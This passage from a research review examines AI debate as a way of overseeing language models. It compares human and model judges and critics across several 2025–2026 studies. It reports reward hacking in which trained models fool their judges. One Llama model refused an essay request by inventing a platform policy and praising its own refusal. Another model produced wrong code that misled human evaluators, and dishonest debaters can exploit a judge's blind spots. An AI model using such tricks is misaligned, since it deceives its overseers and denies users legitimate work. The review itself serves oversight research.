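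These results may be compatible, because only reinforcement learning lets a proposer reuse a trick across questions and keep improving it against a frozen critic. The DeepMind runs offer some evidence that such tricks transfer easily. The gap in reward between training problems and new ones was much smaller with a model judge than with the answer key. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the data, the gap widened greatly with the answer key but only a little with the model judge. They interpret this to mean that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A trick that fools the judge on a few problems may therefore work on most others, including new ones.

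The critics also worked under different conditions. Arcadia averaged over many critiques, which strengthened its ordinary critic. Its debaters could not reason before writing, while DeepMind's could, which gave a trained critic more opportunity to look for real errors and discard false ones.

Neither result settles the question. Arcadia Alignment called its own findings on critic optimisation inconclusive. The evidence from Kenton and colleagues is too weak to support the word "essential". They mention their frozen-critic experiments in one sentence, together with experiments that allowed draws, and give no accuracy figures. They also don't say how capable the frozen critics were, so those critics may have failed because they were poor at finding errors rather than because they were frozen.

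A fair test would start with two copies of the same critic, freeze one, train the other, and train the proposer the same amount against each. It would have to continue past the point where RLAIF begins to lose accuracy, because a critic's ability to adapt should matter most there. The Qwen team also listed a frozen critic among the comparisons it still needed to run.

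## People, weaker models and stronger models as judges

In every reinforcement learning run on debates so far, the judge has been a language model. The 2018 proposal, however, aimed to extend people's judgment to questions they could not settle alone. Model judges are cheap enough to give many thousands of verdicts, but we can learn about human supervision from these runs only if people and models respond to debates in similar ways. Similar average accuracy isn't enough, because training rewards debaters for exploiting the judge's mistakes, so it also matters whether people and models make the same ones.

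### Judges who begin with an opinion

The judges in the study by Michael and colleagues had not read the story and had little reason to prefer either answer, but people who judge real questions often have opinions already. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists prior beliefs, limited attention and reasoning flaws as sources of systematic error in training signals. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues gave a similar warning in *Confirmation Bias* after reanalysing earlier work that had seemed to show that a simple oversight method helped.

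Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on people with strong views about COVID-19. From 650 candidates they selected 34 who held mainstream scientific views and 34 who were sceptical of them. The participants judged claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks, from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants. Participants judged each claim before and after a three-round session, and could ask questions during it.

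| Participants | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Final accuracy was higher with debate than with consultancy, by 15 points among mainstream participants and by only 5 among sceptics (not statistically significant). The lead was larger in the mainstream group because consultancy made that group less accurate. Mainstream participants who started with the right answer kept it only 39.5% of the time when a consultant argued for a false one.

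### Ten topics and 507 people

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports a broader comparison, with 507 people and eight language models as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with no special training, debated pairs of statements, one true and one false, over three rounds of at most 100 words per speech. The pairs covered ten topics in science and technology, with ten pairs per topic. One pair was about whether the American government in the 1970s banned supersonic passenger flights, or paid for research into them and decided they weren't viable.

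Each person took part in only one session. Among the 92 who read a debate and then answered alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their confidence rose more than the debate readers' did.

The percentages correspond to small numbers of people. After a debate, 19 people corrected a wrong answer and 4 gave up a right one. After a consultancy, 16 corrected a wrong answer and 18 gave up a right one. Debate led to about as many corrections as consultancy, but misled far fewer people who had been right. Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern. At every level of initial confidence, their participants gave up right answers less often after debate, while the two methods did not differ significantly in how often participants corrected wrong ones.

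The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect, and roughly ten points is a better estimate. The debate group started about nine points below the 50% expected from guessing, so its score would have risen by that much even if everyone had guessed after the debate. The final scores of the debate and consultancy groups differ by nine points, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about a quarter of the time. But another 232 people read debates before discussing them with other judges. Among all 324 people who answered the same question before and after a debate, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, counting only answers given before any discussion.

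The small number of topics is a more serious limit. All ten pairs on a topic depended on one general fact, such as whether anyone has built a working supersonic aircraft, so the hundred pairs amount to far fewer than a hundred independent tests. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, without having subject experts check them. They also required each debater to stay consistent with a general position. In the example, the dishonest debater had to argue that supersonic airliners had never really worked, against an opponent who could mention Concorde. More than 40% of the judges who read a debate and answered alone still reached the wrong answer, even though a lie like that should be easy to refute.

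Both studies used free-form debates, in which debaters don't have to narrow their dispute to one claim that the judge can check. Barnes and colleagues had found such debates unreliable in 2019, and Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues examined the format more recently in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (2026).

### Models that already know the answer

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to model judges, with mixed results:

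| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |

The people and the models had different starting points, which makes the comparison in the paper's title unfair. The title suggests that people learn from debates and weaker models don't, but the larger models had probably seen the relevant facts in training. A person can learn about Concorde from a debate, while a judge that already knows about it has little to gain and may come to doubt what it knows. Carro and colleagues offer much the same explanation.

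They tried to simulate a mistaken person by instructing models to hold a false general belief. Debate then lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score slightly, from 13.1% to 8.1%, and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures are hard to interpret because the models were told both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if given good reasons. A model that kept the false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

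For training, a judge's accuracy after the debate matters more than how much the debate improved it. If a judge with accuracy a chooses between a true and a false statement, and the winner earns 1 and the loser 0, the true statement earns 2a − 1 more on average. This difference is 0.15 for the people in the table, 0.58 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.81 for GPT-5.2. On these questions, any of the five larger models would have provided a much better reward than a typical participant, including the models that debate did not help. However, Claude Sonnet 4 would have provided a better reward without the debate, since the difference was then 0.71.

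### Equal accuracy with different mistakes

Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o judged the COVID-19 claims with 69.8% accuracy after a debate, about the same as people (70.1%). When the researchers gave GPT-4o the demographic details and beliefs of individual participants to imitate, its accuracy rose to 77–79%.

They took this as a sign that models playing such roles could supervise other models. But a good stand-in should also agree with the people it replaces, and GPT-4o agreed with the human judge on only 67.9% of the same debates. Two judges who were each right 70% of the time and made unrelated mistakes would agree 58% of the time, so GPT-4o and the participants shared some mistakes but far from all. Having GPT-4o imitate a participant's profile didn't help, as agreement was 66.1%.

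A model trained to persuade GPT-4o would therefore learn to exploit some weaknesses that people don't have, and would not be rewarded for finding weaknesses that only people have. In the 2026 training runs by Kenton and colleagues, the judge and debaters had similar architectures and training data. The researchers warn that people supervising a superhuman model might fail in quite different ways from that judge.

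### Learning to fool people through a stand-in

Even if people are the judges, a large training run would need an automated imitation of them, because people can't read every debate. The study by Wen and colleagues shows what can go wrong, though it used ordinary training with no critic. Measured by correlation, its programming reward, which checked only two simple tests, was a good imitation of a human grader. The reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts and only 0.49 between true correctness and human verdicts.

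As a result, training also taught the model to fool evaluators. Some of the trained model's incorrect programs passed all three to five tests that an evaluator had written, even though the model had never seen those tests. Evaluators had not become careless, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests.

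The same thing happened on reading questions when the reward model was trained on general chatbot preferences instead of judgments about stories. Human approval rose by 9.4 points with almost no gain in correctness, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, the model misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to come from rewards that don't measure correctness well, rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

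These results suggest that the tricks a model learns to fool a stand-in for human judges can also fool people, if the stand-in is similar enough to them. A critic might expose some of these tricks, but the study didn't test one.

### How rare errors can decide a debate

A judge that is right nearly all the time can still be easy to exploit. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and colleagues, 2026) argues that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. The danger is greatest when the rules let a debater choose which small question the judge must answer.

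Suppose a true argument has 300 subclaims, and the judge has a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting each one, independently of the others. The chance that the judge would reject at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A dishonest critic can choose which subclaim to dispute, so a critic that has learned where the judge goes wrong would win most of its debates against true arguments. Asking the same judge again wouldn't help, because it would repeat a systematic error.

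*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes one theoretical remedy, which assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, though nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob, who tries to refute it, may also change some of the judge's answers. Alice can then win only with an argument that still holds after those changes. This would put true but fragile arguments at a disadvantage, as the prover–estimator rules did.

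Voudouris, Witte and colleagues suggested juries of varied judges as another remedy. Carro and colleagues tested a version of this by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counting their votes. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and weighting votes by confidence gave 65.3%.

Increasing panels of Claude Sonnet 4 from three copies to seven did not help. When the copies discussed their verdicts, those in the minority tended to adopt the majority's verdict, and in panels of three they did so more often when they were right (25.8%) than when they were wrong (17.7%). Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels that mixed five models from 58.3% to 64.3%. The members of these mixed panels also role-played people with different backgrounds, so we can't tell which kind of variety helped.

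None of the jury experiments used debaters trained to find such blind spots, so they provide little evidence about how reliable a varied jury would remain during training.

### Strong judges and trusted judges

A strong judge is harder to fool. In the 2026 runs by Kenton and colleagues, models in ordinary training learned to hack the judge sooner when it was weaker. But strong judges still make the more harmful kind of mistake, accepting wrong answers. In 14 of the 20 combinations of task, models and format that Elasky and colleagues studied, such mistakes made up at least 70% of the judge's errors. The weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, had a more even split between accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. Even Gemini Pro 1.5, the strongest judge in the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, sometimes missed flaws that the honest debater had pointed out.

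The argument for a weaker judge is that developers may have more reason to trust it. If they suspect that their newest model might mislead them, a copy of that model is a poor choice of judge, since it might favour the debaters or share their blind spots. An older model has a longer record and may be less able to deceive anyone. *limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes the hope that a trusted judge might follow the logical structure of an argument even if its content is too complicated to check.

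Shared blind spots are a problem even without deception. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that training a model against its own verdicts makes its answers more persuasive but not more accurate. The judges in that study had no reference answer, which is also the situation debate is meant for.

Instead of switching models, developers can keep a trusted judge and help it with a critic, a rebuttal or more time to reason. Extra reasoning seems the simplest of these, and researchers at Meta and Yale have tested its effect in training.

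### A trick that fooled the stronger judge too

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained models to follow general instructions that have no answer key, such as requests for essays. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the true standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict its 0-to-9 scores, some directly and others after reasoning. They then trained three other models against the small judges for up to 1,200 steps, with no opponent or critic, and had gpt-oss-120b grade the results.

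With judges that didn't reason, all the trained models eventually hacked the reward. Their scores from the small judge approached the maximum while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed this. With reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, which looked like success.

The researchers then read the outputs. One prompt asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, and a trained Llama model with eight billion parameters refused. It wrote that platform policy forbade writing essays, followed by a statement that its response had ended, praise for the refusal as correct, and a made-up policy banning exactly what the user had asked for. The researchers checked over 100 of this model's outputs and found the same strategy throughout. They rewrote the grading instructions to target the trick, but it still worked on gpt-oss-120b.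 It also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, where the model scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

On fixed answers, a 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored similarly, at 87.8 and 85.9 on a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b. But training with them gave completely different results, which is a reason for caution about choosing a debate judge by its accuracy on a fixed set of transcripts.

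The judges that led to rising scores had first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Judges that learned to reason without those examples led to ordinary reward hacking, in which gpt-oss-120b rated the answers as bad. Most likely, imitation passed on some of the larger model's weaknesses along with its standards, so a trick learned against the small judge worked on both. A stronger model is therefore not an independent check on a weaker one that learned from it.

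A person would notice that the essay was missing. A critic probably would too, and could point it out in one sentence, so debate is a promising way to prevent this kind of hack. In the DeepMind runs, debate prevented a milder form, in which solutions contained made-up praise. But people can miss subtler errors. Those who carefully tested Wen and colleagues' programs still accepted many that were wrong. Human spot checks during a debate run would catch crude tricks but can't rule out subtle ones.

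### Judging research without an answer key

Kenton and colleagues caution that their results on mathematics may not carry over to tasks that involve value judgments or have no clear right answer. Deciding which safety research to pursue is one such task, and *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models do it. Experienced researchers scored proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Models had to identify which of two proposals the researchers preferred.

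Even the experts often disagreed. Their estimated agreement was 53% before discussion. It rose to 68% after discussion when the researchers kept only preferences held with strong confidence. For the final 92 pairs, in which the scores differed by at least two points out of five, it was 77%. The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' preference 60% of the time.

Both numbers are rough. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The human estimate assumes that a different person scores each proposal. A more common measure, in which one person scores both, gives 83% but covers only 50 pairs. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs written for different research questions. On pairs written for the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly a proposal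 answered it.

If these verdicts served as a reward, the proposal that experts prefer would earn 0.20 more than the other with the model as judge, and 0.54 more with a person. A model in training could still learn from a difference of 0.20, but persuasive writing could cancel it without swaying the judge much.

The judge's prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compared models' judgements of research proposals with expert opinion. Llama 3.3 70B, an old model by then, recognised every sound proposal but only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals and still approved 74.4% of the sound ones. If approval earned a reward of 1 and rejection earned 0, sound proposals would earn on average 0.05 more than unsound ones with the first prompt and 0.30 more with the second.

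The models in TASTE judged without a debate, so a critic might improve their choices. But Elasky and colleagues found that critics helped on code and logic only when the critics could classify solutions better than the judge. If the best available model can barely tell which proposal experts prefer, a critic built from that model may not help the judge much, and a person may have to supply the missing judgment.
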